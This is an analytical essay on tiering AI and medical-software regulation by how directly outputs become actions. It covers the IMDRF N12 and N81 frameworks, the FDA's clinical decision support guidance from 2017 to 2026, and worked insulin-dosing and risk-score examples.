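# Regulating AI by how directly its outputs become actions

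## What it means to regulate by causal directness

An AI system's output may be a number, a label, a draft letter or a command to another machine. Some outputs reach a person who decides what to do with them, while others take effect without any human decision. An output is more causally direct the fewer independent human decisions stand between it and its effect in the world. Regulating by causal directness means imposing heavier legal duties on systems whose outputs pass through fewer such decisions. Medical regulators have used versions of this idea since the 1980s. AI systems now send messages, run code and buy things, which raises the question of whether the idea would work for AI in general.

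Insulin dosing is a useful example because the same calculation can lead to an injection with any degree of directness. People who take insulin for diabetes often need a dose before each meal. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, and too much can lower it enough to kill them. Suppose a patient is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, so she needs 6 units for the meal. Her blood sugar is also 60 points above its target, and one unit lowers it by about 30, so she needs 2 more. The right dose is 8 units. But someone has mistakenly entered her carbohydrate ratio as one unit for every 5 grams, so the software returns 14.

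What happens to the software's figure of 14 units depends on the hospital's setup. The software may show it as a reference value beside the glucose readings while the clinician works out a dose. The clinician might notice the odd figure and look again, but even if not, the patient still gets the 8 units the clinician worked out. The software may instead recommend 14 units in an order that the clinician must sign, or place an order that goes through at a set time unless a supervising nurse cancels it. Or it may send the command straight to a pump on the patient's body, which delivers the 14 units without anyone's approval.

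The calculation and the mistake are the same in each case, and only the path from output to act differs. The cases can be compared by what happens if the people involved do nothing, perhaps because the ward is busy. With the reference value or the recommendation, the patient receives no insulin. With the cancel button, she receives 14 units, though somebody had a chance to prevent it. With the pump, she receives the 14 units and nobody had a chance to prevent it at that meal. She and her doctor had decided to use the pump, but they did so before this number existed and so could not have caught the error in it.

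Medical software exists at both ends of this range. In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, gives the example of a program that calculates a mealtime dose for diabetic patients from their food, blood glucose and expected activity. At the other end, *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers software that calculates a dose and commands a connected pump to deliver it. The FDA authorised the first such controller, Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ, in December 2019. It has since extended its authorisation of another, Insulet's SmartAdjust, from type 1 diabetes to adults with type 2. The agency warned that incorrect calculations and commands could still occur, according to Health Data Management's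 *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*.

### Outputs, decisions and declared purposes

An output is whatever a system produces, and an action is an effect outside the system, such as insulin entering the bloodstream, a payment being sent, or a file being deleted. The word "independent" in the definition of causal directness excludes rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without a review that could have changed the result. A clinician who signs forty orders in a row without opening any of them has hardly made forty decisions. If a system's reviewer rubber-stamps everything, the system is in effect as direct as the insulin pump, even if the hospital's procedures require review.

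One cause of rubber-stamping is automation bias, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) defines as people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. It can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because the software didn't flag it.

A regulator who assesses a product before sale cannot observe how clinicians act on its outputs, and must rely on the product's intended purpose ("intended use" in US law), which is the use the manufacturer declares in its labels, instructions and specifications. Friedman (2024), in *An Overview of Clinical Decision Support Software*, collected such declarations from products on the US market. The label of CLEWICU, a prediction tool, offers its predictions "for reference only" and warns against basing treatment decisions on them alone. The label of Acumen HPI, which predicts dangerously low blood pressure,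 has almost the same wording. Labels like these present a product's output as a reference value on a screen, but they are instructions to clinicians, not evidence of what clinicians do.

Technically identical products can also face different rules because their declared purposes differ. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that a foundation model (a large general model on which other firms build products) may carry only transparency duties when a hospital uses it for administration, but becomes regulated device software when it gives clinical advice about a particular patient. Manufacturers therefore have some room to influence which rules apply by how they describe a product. Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic database software as medical devices*, describe a standing tension between manufacturers, who want clear duties, and regulators,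 who want to stop firms from escaping regulation just by avoiding medical claims. They read a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice as a sign that courts will look more at what software does and less at how its maker advertises it.

Two categories of medical software recur in these debates. Software as a medical device is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, such as a dose calculator on a phone. This category excludes software meant to drive a hardware device, so the IMDRF framework leaves out the pump controller, the most direct of the insulin arrangements. Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations, such as the reference value and the unsigned order.

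Outside medicine, the hard case is the agent, an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. An agent's declared purpose is a weaker guide to its risks than a medical product's is. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes those risks to the environment where the agent operates, the tools it can reach and the permissions it holds, which may all have little to do with its intended purpose. For example, an office assistant that can only read a mailbox may have the same product description as one that can also send mail and pay invoices.

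Current rules barely account for that difference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scored six regulatory regimes on how far they cover AI agents. Four scored zero, and the other two scored one point each, one for mentioning agents in a voluntary framework and one for a standard that lists autonomy as a source of risk. In the survey's example, MedScan AI, a system in a health centre in the Indian state of Karnataka, is authorised to order a confirmatory test without a human. On the survey's reading, the system complies with India's medical device rules and would also comply with the European Union's device regulation and AI Act if its maker sold it there.

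### Risk-based regulation and its tiers

A tier is a class of systems with the same legal obligations. Tiers based on directness are a version of risk-based regulation, a much older scheme in which obligations rise with expected harm. Expected harm depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be and how many people it would reach. A product that can do little damage may face only basic duties, such as registration and accurate labelling, while one that can do more may need clinical testing, review by an outside body before sale and monitoring afterwards. The reason for having more than one tier is that, as Thorogood and colleagues observe, weak rules might expose the public to undue risk, while onerous or uncertain ones can discourage people from developing useful software.

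US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Where the baseline duties, called general controls, are not enough to assure safety, class II adds special controls written for the type of device, and class III requires FDA approval before sale. A new type of device is automatically placed in class III, whatever its risk, until the FDA reclassifies it.

The FDA moved the pump controller to class II and attached many conditions. The manufacturer must supply clinical data that represent the intended patients and a human factors study, which tests whether real users can operate the device safely. The controller must record its commands and malfunctions. It may normally take glucose readings from only one cleared type of monitor and send commands to only one cleared type of pump. The agency can also require the manufacturer to keep collecting data after sale to look for rare harms.

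According to Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019), earlier software that controlled insulin delivery automatically had reached the market in class III, as part of single, predefined systems. Software that doses patients without a person's approval has therefore been placed in two different classes. The legal test for class II is whether regulators know enough to write special controls that give reasonable assurance of safety, which depends on evidence and can't be determined from directness alone.

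Regulators can also base tiers on criteria other than causal directness. They can use the stakes of the application, as the EU's AI Act does when it lists the dispatch of emergency services among its high-risk areas. They can use the capability of the model, on the theory that a very capable general model could do harm in many uses at once. Or they can attach duties to the developer, so that a company building the most advanced systems is responsible for how it operates as well as for what it sells. Regulators often combine criteria. The IMDRF's scale, for example, uses both the role of the output and the seriousness of the patient's condition.

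### The reviewer as a safeguard

The argument for directness tiers depends on whether a person reviews the output before it is acted on. A clinician who sees a recommended dose of 14, knows the patient and has a minute to think may notice that it is nearly double the patient's usual dose. If someone like that reviews every output, a regulator can allow the software onto the market with less proof beforehand, because the reviewer may catch errors that testing missed. Without this review, safety depends on the software's accuracy and built-in safeguards, so the developer should have to prove more before release.

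*FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* traces this approach to a 1987 draft policy, which the FDA restated in 1989. The policy exempted software from registration and premarket notification if it left an opportunity for competent human intervention. Makers of software that left no such opportunity had to notify the agency before selling it. Current US law has a narrower form of the same idea. Some decision support software is not a medical device if, among other conditions, its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the recommendation. Australia has a comparable exemption. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* lists its conditions, including that the manufacturer must not intend the software to replace a health professional's clinical judgement.

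These exemptions move work from the developer to the clinician. *Traffic Light Coding System for Engaging With AI in Surgery* argues that because exempt software gets less oversight, surgeons who use it need to be better educated about the risks and more active in managing them. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* notes that the clinician's independent role also helps shield developers from regulatory attention.

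All of this assumes that reviewers really do catch errors, and a little arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. Let *p* be its pass-through rate, the share of those wrong outputs that still become actions. Then

share of outputs that end as wrong actions = *e* × *p*

For a pump that nobody supervises, *p*, the share of wrong outputs that become wrong doses, is 1. In an invented example, advisory software is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer stops nine errors in ten, so *p* is 0.1 and 0.2% of outputs end as wrong doses. An unsupervised pump would have to be wrong only once in 500 doses to do as well. The reviewer therefore allows advisory software to be ten times less accurate for the same number of wrong doses, and a lighter legal tier depends on the reviewer doing so. If the reviewer stops only one error in ten, *p* is 0.9 and 1.8%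 of outputs end as wrong doses. Almost all of the allowance is then gone, though the label, the workflow and the legal tier have not changed. The value of *p* for working clinicians has to be measured by experiment and cannot be established by a manufacturer's declaration.

The formula overstates the benefit of review in some respects. Reviewers can reject or delay a correct output, and a late insulin dose can itself cause harm. Reviewers also have nothing to review when software fails to flag a deteriorating patient, and a clinician who has come to depend on the alerts may not check on the patient.

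Time is the limit that the FDA takes most seriously. Under its guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the independent-review condition, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to examine the basis for the recommendation. The agency adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. But people can disagree about which decisions are urgent. In 2014, the IMDRF put the mealtime insulin calculator in the second-lowest of four categories because it aids treatment of a condition where timing is not normally critical to avoiding death or lasting harm. The FDA's 2026 guidance describes the same calculator in nearly the same words but counts it as a device, partly because it supports time-critical decisions. The agency's other reason is that the calculator's user is a patient, so no professional reviews the number before the injection.

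## The inform, drive and treat scale in medical software

In September 2014, an international working group finished the framework that places the mealtime insulin calculator in the second-lowest of four categories. Regulators and manufacturers usually call the framework N12, after its IMDRF document number. According to the National Law Review, an FDA official led the group, which included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden, as well as industry associations and some interested companies. The official was Bakul Patel, whom *IMDRF Proposes Framework for Regulating Device Software, Auditing Organizations* (Gaffney, 2014) identifies as the author of the FDA's guidance on mobile medical apps.

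N12 has no legal force. It states that it is not a regulatory classification and that further work is needed before anyone uses it as one. The group's March draft had recommended controls for each category, including outside checks of clinical effectiveness for the software with the highest impact (IMDRF, *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, 2014). The draft drew more than 700 comments. The group then replaced its section on controls and oversight with general advice to developers, according to Patel's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (August 2014). N12's categories carry no obligations, so they are not tiers. National regulators have to add the obligations, and each has fitted its own rules to the framework differently, according to *Impact of the Regulatory Framework on Medical Device Software Manufacturers*.

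### The definitions and the grid

The manufacturer declares how much a product's output matters to a healthcare decision and how serious the patient's situation is, and the product's category depends on both.

At the top level, software treats or diagnoses, and its output leads to immediate or near-term action. Treating includes connecting to other medical devices, medicines, general-purpose actuators or any other means of giving therapy. Diagnosing includes screening and detection. At the middle level, software drives clinical management, so its output guides the next diagnostic step or treatment. It might help a clinician use a drug safely, predict the risk of a disease, identify early signs of it or contribute to a definitive diagnosis. At the lowest level, software informs clinical management by presenting options or gathering relevant information, and its output will not trigger immediate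 or near-term action.

A situation is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health, or to limit a threat to public health. Patients may be fragile and may need major treatment quickly. In a serious situation, accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions such as biopsies, or timely treatment is important to limit irreversible harm. The disease progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable, and a delay would not normally cause death or lasting disability. In a non-serious situation, accuracy is important but not critical. The condition changes slowly and predictably, and clinicians can manage it with minor, usually non-invasive treatment.

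N12 combines the two factors in a grid. The scores in brackets are an addition that makes the pattern easier to see.

| Situation | Inform (*d* = 1) | Drive (*d* = 2) | Treat or diagnose (*d* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (*s* = 3) | II | III | IV |
| Serious (*s* = 2) | I | II | III |
| Non-serious (*s* = 1) | I | I | II |

With severity *s* and directness *d* scored this way, one formula gives all nine cells:

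category = max(1, *s* + *d* − 2)

Moving one step up in severity and one step down in directness leaves the sum unchanged, so software that treats a serious condition and software that drives care in a critical one are both in category III. The only exception is software that informs care in a non-serious situation. Its sum would be zero, but the formula raises it to category I.

Under the formula, software that only informs can score no higher than 3 + 1 − 2, or category II, even if the patient's life is at stake. In later advice on clinical evidence, IMDRF (2017) called independent review of the evidence more important for category III and above, which such software can never reach. The distinction is not strict, since the reviewers may be the manufacturer's own staff if they have no conflict of interest and had no significant part in developing the product.

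A product offered for several conditions takes the highest category that any of them would give it. A product also keeps its own category when it becomes a module in a larger system. This second rule is a problem if the categories are meant to measure directness, because the larger system may determine whether anyone looks at the module's output before it leads to action.

### Is one step of directness worth one step of severity?

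Patel's slides group nine criteria into four categories "based on similarity of impact", which is the closest thing to a reason for the even trade. Neither the slides nor the final text includes a measurement of impact or an argument that the steps are equal.

The pass-through rate can show what would have to be true for the trade to be fair. With *e* again the error rate and *p* the pass-through rate, let *h* be the average harm that a wrong action does. Then

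expected harm per output = *e* × *p* × *h*

A step of severity changes *h*, and a step of directness is supposed to change *p*. Adding the two scores makes sense if each step multiplies the expected harm by about the same factor.

Suppose that a wrong action does ten times as much harm in a critical situation as in a serious one, and that two products are equally accurate. The first treats a serious condition with no reviewer, so its *p* is 1. The second drives care in a critical situation, and a clinician reviews its output. Both are in category III. If the clinician stops nine errors in ten, the two products do the same expected harm and the shared category is fair. If the clinician stops only one in ten, the second product does nine times as much expected harm as the first.

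Category II relies even more on reviewers, because it includes both software that treats a non-serious condition and software that informs care in a critical one. If each step in severity again multiplies the harm from an error by ten, an error in the critical case does 100 times as much harm, so the second kind of software is as safe as the first only if its reviewers stop 99 of every 100 errors.

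These factors of ten are invented, and the real ones must vary between diseases and between hospitals. A grid with four categories cannot be exact, and N12 presents its categories only as a ranking. Still, the grid cannot trade severity against directness fairly in every case. A step in directness has almost no effect where reviewers approve whatever they see, while the effect of a step in severity doesn't depend on how carefully anyone reviews. The grid gives products the same credit for having a reviewer, whether that reviewer checks carefully or approves everything.

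### Stroke scans and skin lesions

An ischaemic stroke happens when a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain, and a haemorrhagic stroke happens when a blood vessel bleeds. Clot-dissolving drugs can save brain tissue in an ischaemic stroke but worsen the bleeding in a haemorrhagic one, so doctors need to tell the two apart quickly. N12 describes software that analyses brain images for this purpose and places it in category IV because it makes a diagnosis in a critical situation. This is sensible because a doctor with minutes to act has little chance to check the software's reading.

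But a doctor still decides whether to give the drug. Another of the framework's examples is an app that listens for interrupted breathing through a phone's microphone and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper. Its output takes effect without any human decision. Both products have the top score for directness, but the app is one category lower, in III, because its situation is classed as only serious.

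The top column thus combines actions, such as sounding the tone, with diagnoses, which change nothing in the patient's body until somebody treats her. There is still a case for grouping them, because if a doctor has only the software's diagnosis to go on, the decision to treat is hardly independent of it, and an error will probably carry over into the treatment. The March draft reflected this reasoning by reserving the top level for software that supplies "primary or the only information (sole determinant)", in the words of IMDRF's slides, but the final text dropped the phrase. Without it, a diagnosis that three other tests will confirm may count as the most direct kind of output, just like one that nobody can check.

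The most direct products, such as the pump controller, are mostly missing from the grid because they drive medical hardware. Patel's slides place closed-loop interventions with no clinical intermediary outside the grid for this reason. The breathing app is inside because a phone is not a medical device.

The skin-lesion examples fall on either side of the border between diagnosing and driving. A program that maps a lesion's growth patterns to provide a diagnosis, or to identify whether the lesion is malignant, is in category IV. A program that takes pictures and monitors growth to supplement the other information a clinician uses to make the same diagnosis is in category III. Both programs address the same disease and might use the same pictures, so the category depends on how much the manufacturer says the output should count.

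The border between inform and drive is no firmer. The framework explains that the second program drives care because it aids diagnosis by aggregating relevant information, but aggregating relevant information is also part of the definition of the inform level. A manufacturer who emphasised that phrase could argue for category II, which is on the other side of the line that IMDRF later drew for independent review.

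### The insulin calculator and other doubtful cases

N12 treats the insulin calculator as driving care in a serious situation, which scores 2 + 2 − 2, or category II. But under a note to the definition of a serious situation, the situation counts as critical if lay users, meaning people without medical training, use the software without support from specialised professionals. The example describes the calculator as helping "diabetic patients" and mentions no professional. Perhaps the working group assumed that a doctor oversees the patient's care. If not, the calculator belongs in category III under that note.

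The directness score is also disputable. The definition of driving care includes helping someone use a medicine safely, which supports the group's choice. But a patient who reads a dose before a meal will usually inject it within minutes, and the top level covers information for immediate treatment. On that reading, the calculator is in category III if a professional supports the patient and category IV if not. The program that returned 14 units instead of 8 could therefore be in any of three categories.

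The note on lay users is right that software is more dangerous when no expert is involved, but it adjusts for this on the severity side of the grid. When a patient manages diabetes alone, errors are less likely to be noticed, but the disease is no more severe.

Several other examples cite one criterion and then argue for another:

- For software that predicts the risk of stroke or heart disease, the text cites the criterion for informing care in a critical situation. Its explanation describes finding early signs of a condition that is not time-critical, which is driving care in a serious situation.
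- For software that guides the next diagnostic step in astigmatism and software that predicts migraine, the text cites the criterion for driving care in a non-serious situation. Its explanation is that the output will not trigger any immediate or near-term action, which is the definition of informing.

None of these slips changes a category, because the two cells confused in each case belong to the same category. They may be only editing errors, but they suggest that people who know the definitions well can confuse neighbouring levels. They also leave a gap in the evidence for the grid. Category II combines three cells, and all its consistent examples come from the middle one, software that drives care in a serious situation. The other two cells are the ones that depend on a reviewer who stops 99 errors in 100. The group gave no example of software that treats a non-serious condition, and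 its only example of software that informs care in a critical situation is the mislabelled stroke predictor.

N12 puts sound therapy for tinnitus, a ringing in the ears, in category III as treatment of a serious condition. But it also describes minor therapeutic intervention as useful for tinnitus, and conditions that need only minor intervention are non-serious by definition. On that reading, the therapy would be in category II.

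### Reliance and error detection

The working group knew that safety depends on the people who use the software. Its list of factors that can raise or lower the danger to patients includes how much users rely on the output, whether they can detect errors in it, and how transparent the software's methods are to them. The group also warns that users may get used to the software, rely on it too much and then fail to question inaccurate results.

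N12 reduces the list to the two factors in the grid, on the grounds that only some aspects can be identified from a product's intended use. It says the others remain important but do not influence the category. *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance* also notes this narrowing and gives the transparency of a product's inputs as an example of what the categories leave out.

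The group had a practical reason for the choice. A manufacturer can declare before sale that its software is an aid to diagnosis, but it cannot know how tired the radiologists using it will be. However, the grid puts a drive-level product in a lower category than one that treats or diagnoses. The likeliest justification is that a person will weigh the product's output against other information, but the category does not take into account whether the person does so.

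The grid's severity score includes an assumption about error detection. N12 assumes that users in a serious situation have enough time to detect erroneous recommendations, because treatment is not normally urgent. It warns that time pressure in a critical situation could affect their ability to reflect on the output. A shortage of time for review raises *s* and a reduced role for the reviewer raises *d*, so the two scores overlap and the formula may count the same weakness twice. The formula does not count the weakness at all when a user has time to review the output but never does.

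### What the 2025 document adds

By March 2024, IMDRF (2024) had concluded that the rapid pace of technological change had "tested" its documents on medical software and that they needed refinement. In January 2025 it published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81. N81 supplements N12 without replacing it. Like N12, it isn't binding, and by its own terms it is neither regulation nor guidance. It also covers software inside hardware devices, so the pump controller is now in scope.

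N81 lists many features for describing a product, and several relate to how directly its output becomes an action. One is timing, or whether the output arrives early in a course of care (as in triage), midway (as in marking out organs on a scan) or late. Timing alone reveals little about who decides, because the late group includes both a dose suggested for a clinician to consider and glucose readings that automatically control a patient's background insulin.

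Another feature is the output's role in the workflow, meaning what it contributes to a decision, what it replaces and which later steps depend on it. IMDRF gives the example of two versions of pain-relief software. One is used alongside medication by cancer patients having chemotherapy. The other is for people with osteoarthritis who cannot take other pain relief. The second could be riskier because the patient has no other treatment if it fails. N12's grid would put both in the treat column and has no place to record the difference.

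The most useful addition is a scale with four degrees of autonomy, which describes how far a system's output takes effect without a user's approval or intervention. The insulin arrangements fit the scale fairly well.

| Degree of autonomy | What happens to the output | Insulin example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A user considers it when making a decision | A reference value, or an order that a clinician must sign |
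| Supervised | It takes effect without approval, but a user can intervene or stop the device | An order that goes through unless a nurse cancels it |
| Conditionally autonomous | It takes effect without a user only for certain results or circumstances | Routine doses go straight to the pump, and unusual ones wait for approval |
| Autonomous | It takes effect without user intervention | Every dose goes straight to the pump |

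This scale measures causal directness better than inform, drive and treat do, because it is based on whether a person has to act before the output takes effect. It separates software that acts unless someone cancels from software that waits for a signature, which N12 cannot do. But it puts a reference value and an unsigned order together at the bottom, so it doesn't distinguish among products that wait for a human decision. It also assumes that the user considers the output, so software counts as non-autonomous even if the clinician signs without reading.

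IMDRF changed whose consideration counts while drafting N81. The 2024 draft, *Medical Device Software Considerations for Device and Risk Characterization*, had two scales. One measured how automated the task was. The other measured clinical autonomy, and it classed software as autonomous if no clinical user was in the loop, even if a patient was. An insulin calculator that a patient uses alone would have been at the top of the second scale. The final version merged the two scales and refers to any user, so the same calculator is now at the bottom. N81 does recommend describing autonomy separately for clinical users, and it includes a question for manufacturers about whether the person in the loop is a health professional, but it doesn't specify how much the answer should matter.

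A fuller example in N81 shows how software can affect care by not flagging patients. The product searches health records for signs of prediabetes and shows clinicians only the patients whose score exceeds a threshold. Clinicians review every patient it flags but may make no decision about the rest. IMDRF calls the product conditionally autonomous and judges the danger modest, because prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it.

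For a more dangerous disease, the same design could defeat the purpose of having a reviewer. Suppose 70% of the software's errors are patients it wrongly leaves out, and each missed follow-up counts as a wrong action. If nothing else in these patients' care catches the omissions, *p* cannot fall below 0.7, however carefully clinicians examine the cases they see.

N81 also suggests setting the probability of a software failure to 1 and looking at what would follow, because no method for calculating that probability has broad support. In the formula for expected harm, this means setting *e* to 1, which leaves the severity of the harm and the chance that something stops the error. N81 advises manufacturers to categorise risk before adding controls, so that safeguards don't lower a product's category. A maximum dose built into an insulin program would presumably be such a safeguard, so it could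 not lower the assessed risk even if it would block 14 units every time. A promise that a clinician will look at each dose can lower the assessed risk, because the degree of autonomy is part of the product's description and so is considered before any controls.

The wording on controls resembles a proposal in the *IMDRF SaMD WG Comment Form* (2024) from EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation. EFPIA also called the draft's levels of autonomy too coarse to last and reported widespread confusion about whether N81 would replace the earlier framework. It asked for an appendix showing how the new features correspond to categories I to IV.

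The final document has no such appendix. Instead, IMDRF states that features may carry "unequal weight" and that rigid categories of risk may not be possible or beneficial everywhere. This is hard to reconcile with a grid that counts every step equally, but IMDRF kept the grid and supplied no other weights. Manufacturers can now describe a product's autonomy in detail, but they still have only the 2014 grid to convert that description into a category.

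## How the US Food and Drug Administration applied the scale

In the United States, the maker of a decision support product must determine whether it is legally a medical device before considering its risk category. Software that isn't a device needs no FDA review, however much harm its advice could do. Congress set the legal test in the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016, and the FDA has published four versions of its policy for applying it, in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2026. The agency based only the 2019 version on the inform, drive and treat scale.

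### The four criteria of the Cures Act

Under the statute, which GovInfo publishes for the US government, decision support software is not a device if its intended purpose meets four criteria:

1. Inputs: the software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements.
2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general material such as clinical guidelines.
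3. Recommendations: it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Review: it enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them.

Of the four criteria, only those on recommendation and review have much to do with causal directness, and none refers to how ill the patient is. FDA (2026) lists both software that suggests allergy drugs and software that suggests chemotherapy for a confirmed cancer as products that can qualify.

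Severity matters only under a separate power, which lets the FDA bring exempt software back into device law if it finds that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must publish its evidence and a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also consider the likelihood and severity of harm, how far the software is meant to support a professional's judgement, whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the advice, and who will use it. Congress therefore asked the agency to weigh severity and directness together, as the IMDRF's grid does, but only when the agency wants to override an exemption.

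### The 2019 draft: "support" as "inform"

The FDA's first draft, in 2017, focused on whether a doctor could verify the software's reasoning. Manufacturers wanted the agency to consider risk as well. MobiHealthNews' *Clinical Decision Support Coalition letter criticizes FDA's stance on CDS* quotes an industry group's complaint that the FDA had helped identify the disease and the software's role as the two factors behind risk, and now "inexplicably abandons that international consensus".

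In September 2019 the FDA issued a second draft that used the N12 framework. Bakul Patel, who had led the group behind N12, told MedTech Dive that the agency had tried to match the statute's language to the framework's. It equated the statute's phrase "supporting or providing recommendations" with informing clinical management. In the agency's view, software that drives care, treats or diagnoses went beyond recommendations and so remained a device.

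The draft also offered enforcement discretion, a regulator's declared choice not to enforce rules that legally apply. It covered software that informs care in a non-serious situation but doesn't let the professional review its basis. For software that professionals use and that meets the input and information criteria, the draft worked like this:

| Patient's situation | Informs, and the professional can review the basis | Informs, but the professional cannot review the basis | Drives, treats or diagnoses |
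|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Not a device | Device | Device |
| Serious | Not a device | Device | Device |
| Non-serious | Not a device | Device, but rules unenforced | Device |

The draft reproduced N12's grid but did not follow its ranking. It exempted software that informs care in a critical situation, which is in category II, if the professional could review the software's basis. But it still treated software that drives care in a non-serious situation as a device, even though that software is in category I, which N12 ranks as the lowest risk.

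Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who headed the coalition that had criticised the 2017 draft, wanted the FDA to also leave alone software that drives care in non-serious situations and software that informs care in serious ones. Together with the kind that the FDA had already agreed not to police, these make up all of category I, so Thompson was in effect asking the agency to treat everything that its own framework placed in that category the same way.

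Thompson's legal objection was to the line between software that informs care and software that drives it. He told MobiHealthNews that guiding a decision, which is how N12 describes driving care, is the same as providing recommendations for it, and he called the FDA's line "a distinction without substance". The FDA's answer in the draft was that clinicians rely on software that drives care, whereas information that only informs care is not necessary to their decisions. But the statute implies some reliance, because it requires only that professionals not rely *primarily* on the software.

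Others found the line between levels hard to apply. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy called the draft "vague" on how manufacturers should tell the levels apart. MITA, an imaging industry group, asked how much of a decision at each level should come from the software's information and how much from the user. The Federation of American Hospitals argued in *FAH Comments on FDA CDS Draft Guidance* (2020) that the policy departed from the statute.

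The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on FDA Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) proposed a different line, based on whether the clinician or the algorithm originates the action. The association supported continued FDA oversight of any software that automatically determines treatment. That line is closer to causal directness than the border between "inform" and "drive". It would separate an insulin order that waits for a signature from one that goes through unless a nurse cancels it. It would not help with rubber-stamping, because the clinician would still formally originate the action.

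### The 2022 guidance: single answers and urgent decisions

The final guidance of September 2022 kept only a reference to N12 for further reading. The FDA (2022) considered the form of the output and the time available instead of using the categories "inform" and "drive". Software failed the recommendation criterion if it gave a specific output or directive, supported a time-critical decision, or was meant to replace the professional's judgement. It could list treatment options, even in order of priority, but not give a treatment plan for a particular patient. The agency also counted a risk score as a specific output, so software that gave a patient's probability of having a disease was a device.

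The reason was automation bias, which the FDA expected to be stronger when a user sees a single answer instead of several options, or has to act urgently. In effect, the agency was assuming that the pass-through rate, *p*, is higher in both cases.

This approach had an advantage over the 2019 draft because a regulator can see whether a screen shows one option or five, but not whether a doctor will treat the information as a guide or as background. Its weak point was the ranked list. If a busy doctor always picks the first item, the list works like a single recommendation, and the doctor will choose the wrong drug if it is at the top.

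Critics again accused the agency of adding conditions to the statute, which mentions neither single answers nor urgency. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the critics included the chairman of the Senate's health committee and argued that the extra conditions inhibited innovation.

### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. It still considers software that gives a specific output or directive to fail the recommendation criterion. But it now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic and software that directs patients with chronic back pain either to conservative care or to a spine surgeon. The FDA also deleted the sentence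 that made every risk score a specific output.

Law firms disagreed about the legal effect. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the change means that software that gives a single recommendation can fall outside the definition of a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, concluded that such software is still a device, but one the FDA chooses not to regulate. The wording of the guidance supports Gonzalez and Newberger. The immediate result for developers is the same under either reading, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can later decide to regulate the software.

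Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". A deeper difficulty is that the software itself may determine when only one option is appropriate. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists several possible diagnoses but may show just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. If the program wrongly rules out the true diagnosis and shows a single wrong one, the doctor would see only a confident answer. More than one diagnosis deserved consideration, so the reason for leaving the software alone would not hold for that patient.

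The agency also moved its discussion of automation bias and urgency from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion. Urgency fits better there because its main effect is to prevent a proper review. But the National Law Review found wording that still tied urgency to the recommendation criterion and suggested that this might be an oversight. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance to delete a reference of this kind, although many of its examples still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

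Gonzalez and Newberger saw no practical effect in the move, because software that fails either criterion is a device. But it matters which criterion the software fails under the new enforcement discretion. That policy covers software that gives a single recommendation only if it meets the other criteria. Software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion, so it cannot benefit.

### One program, two prediction windows

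A pair of examples in the guidance shows how this works. The software estimates a patient's cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a substance that doctors measure to assess strain on the heart. One version predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events. The other has the same functionality but predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. The criteria apply to them roughly as follows:

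| Criterion | Future events | Next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Met, because the data include no images or continuous signals | Met |
| Information | Met | Met |
| Recommendations | Not met because the output is a single answer, but the FDA overlooks this | Not met |
| Review | Met, if the maker explains the basis well enough | Not met, because the decision is urgent |
| Result | Device, but rules unenforced | Device, with FDA oversight |

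The different treatment makes sense because an error in the 24-hour version is more likely to go unnoticed, and its consequences arrive before anyone can correct it. If the long-range version reports a low risk for a patient whose risk is high, a family doctor might put off prescribing a statin, but would have time to question the number and could measure the patient's risk again at a later visit. If the 24-hour version makes the same error, an emergency doctor might send the patient home.

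The prediction window is only a proxy for the time available to review a prediction. A family doctor with ten minutes per patient may spend a few seconds on a long-range score, while a hospital team might discuss a 24-hour warning for an hour. Another tool that the guidance exempts from enforcement estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The guidance gives no example of a prediction window between 24 hours and 90 days, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that developers cannot tell where the boundary is.

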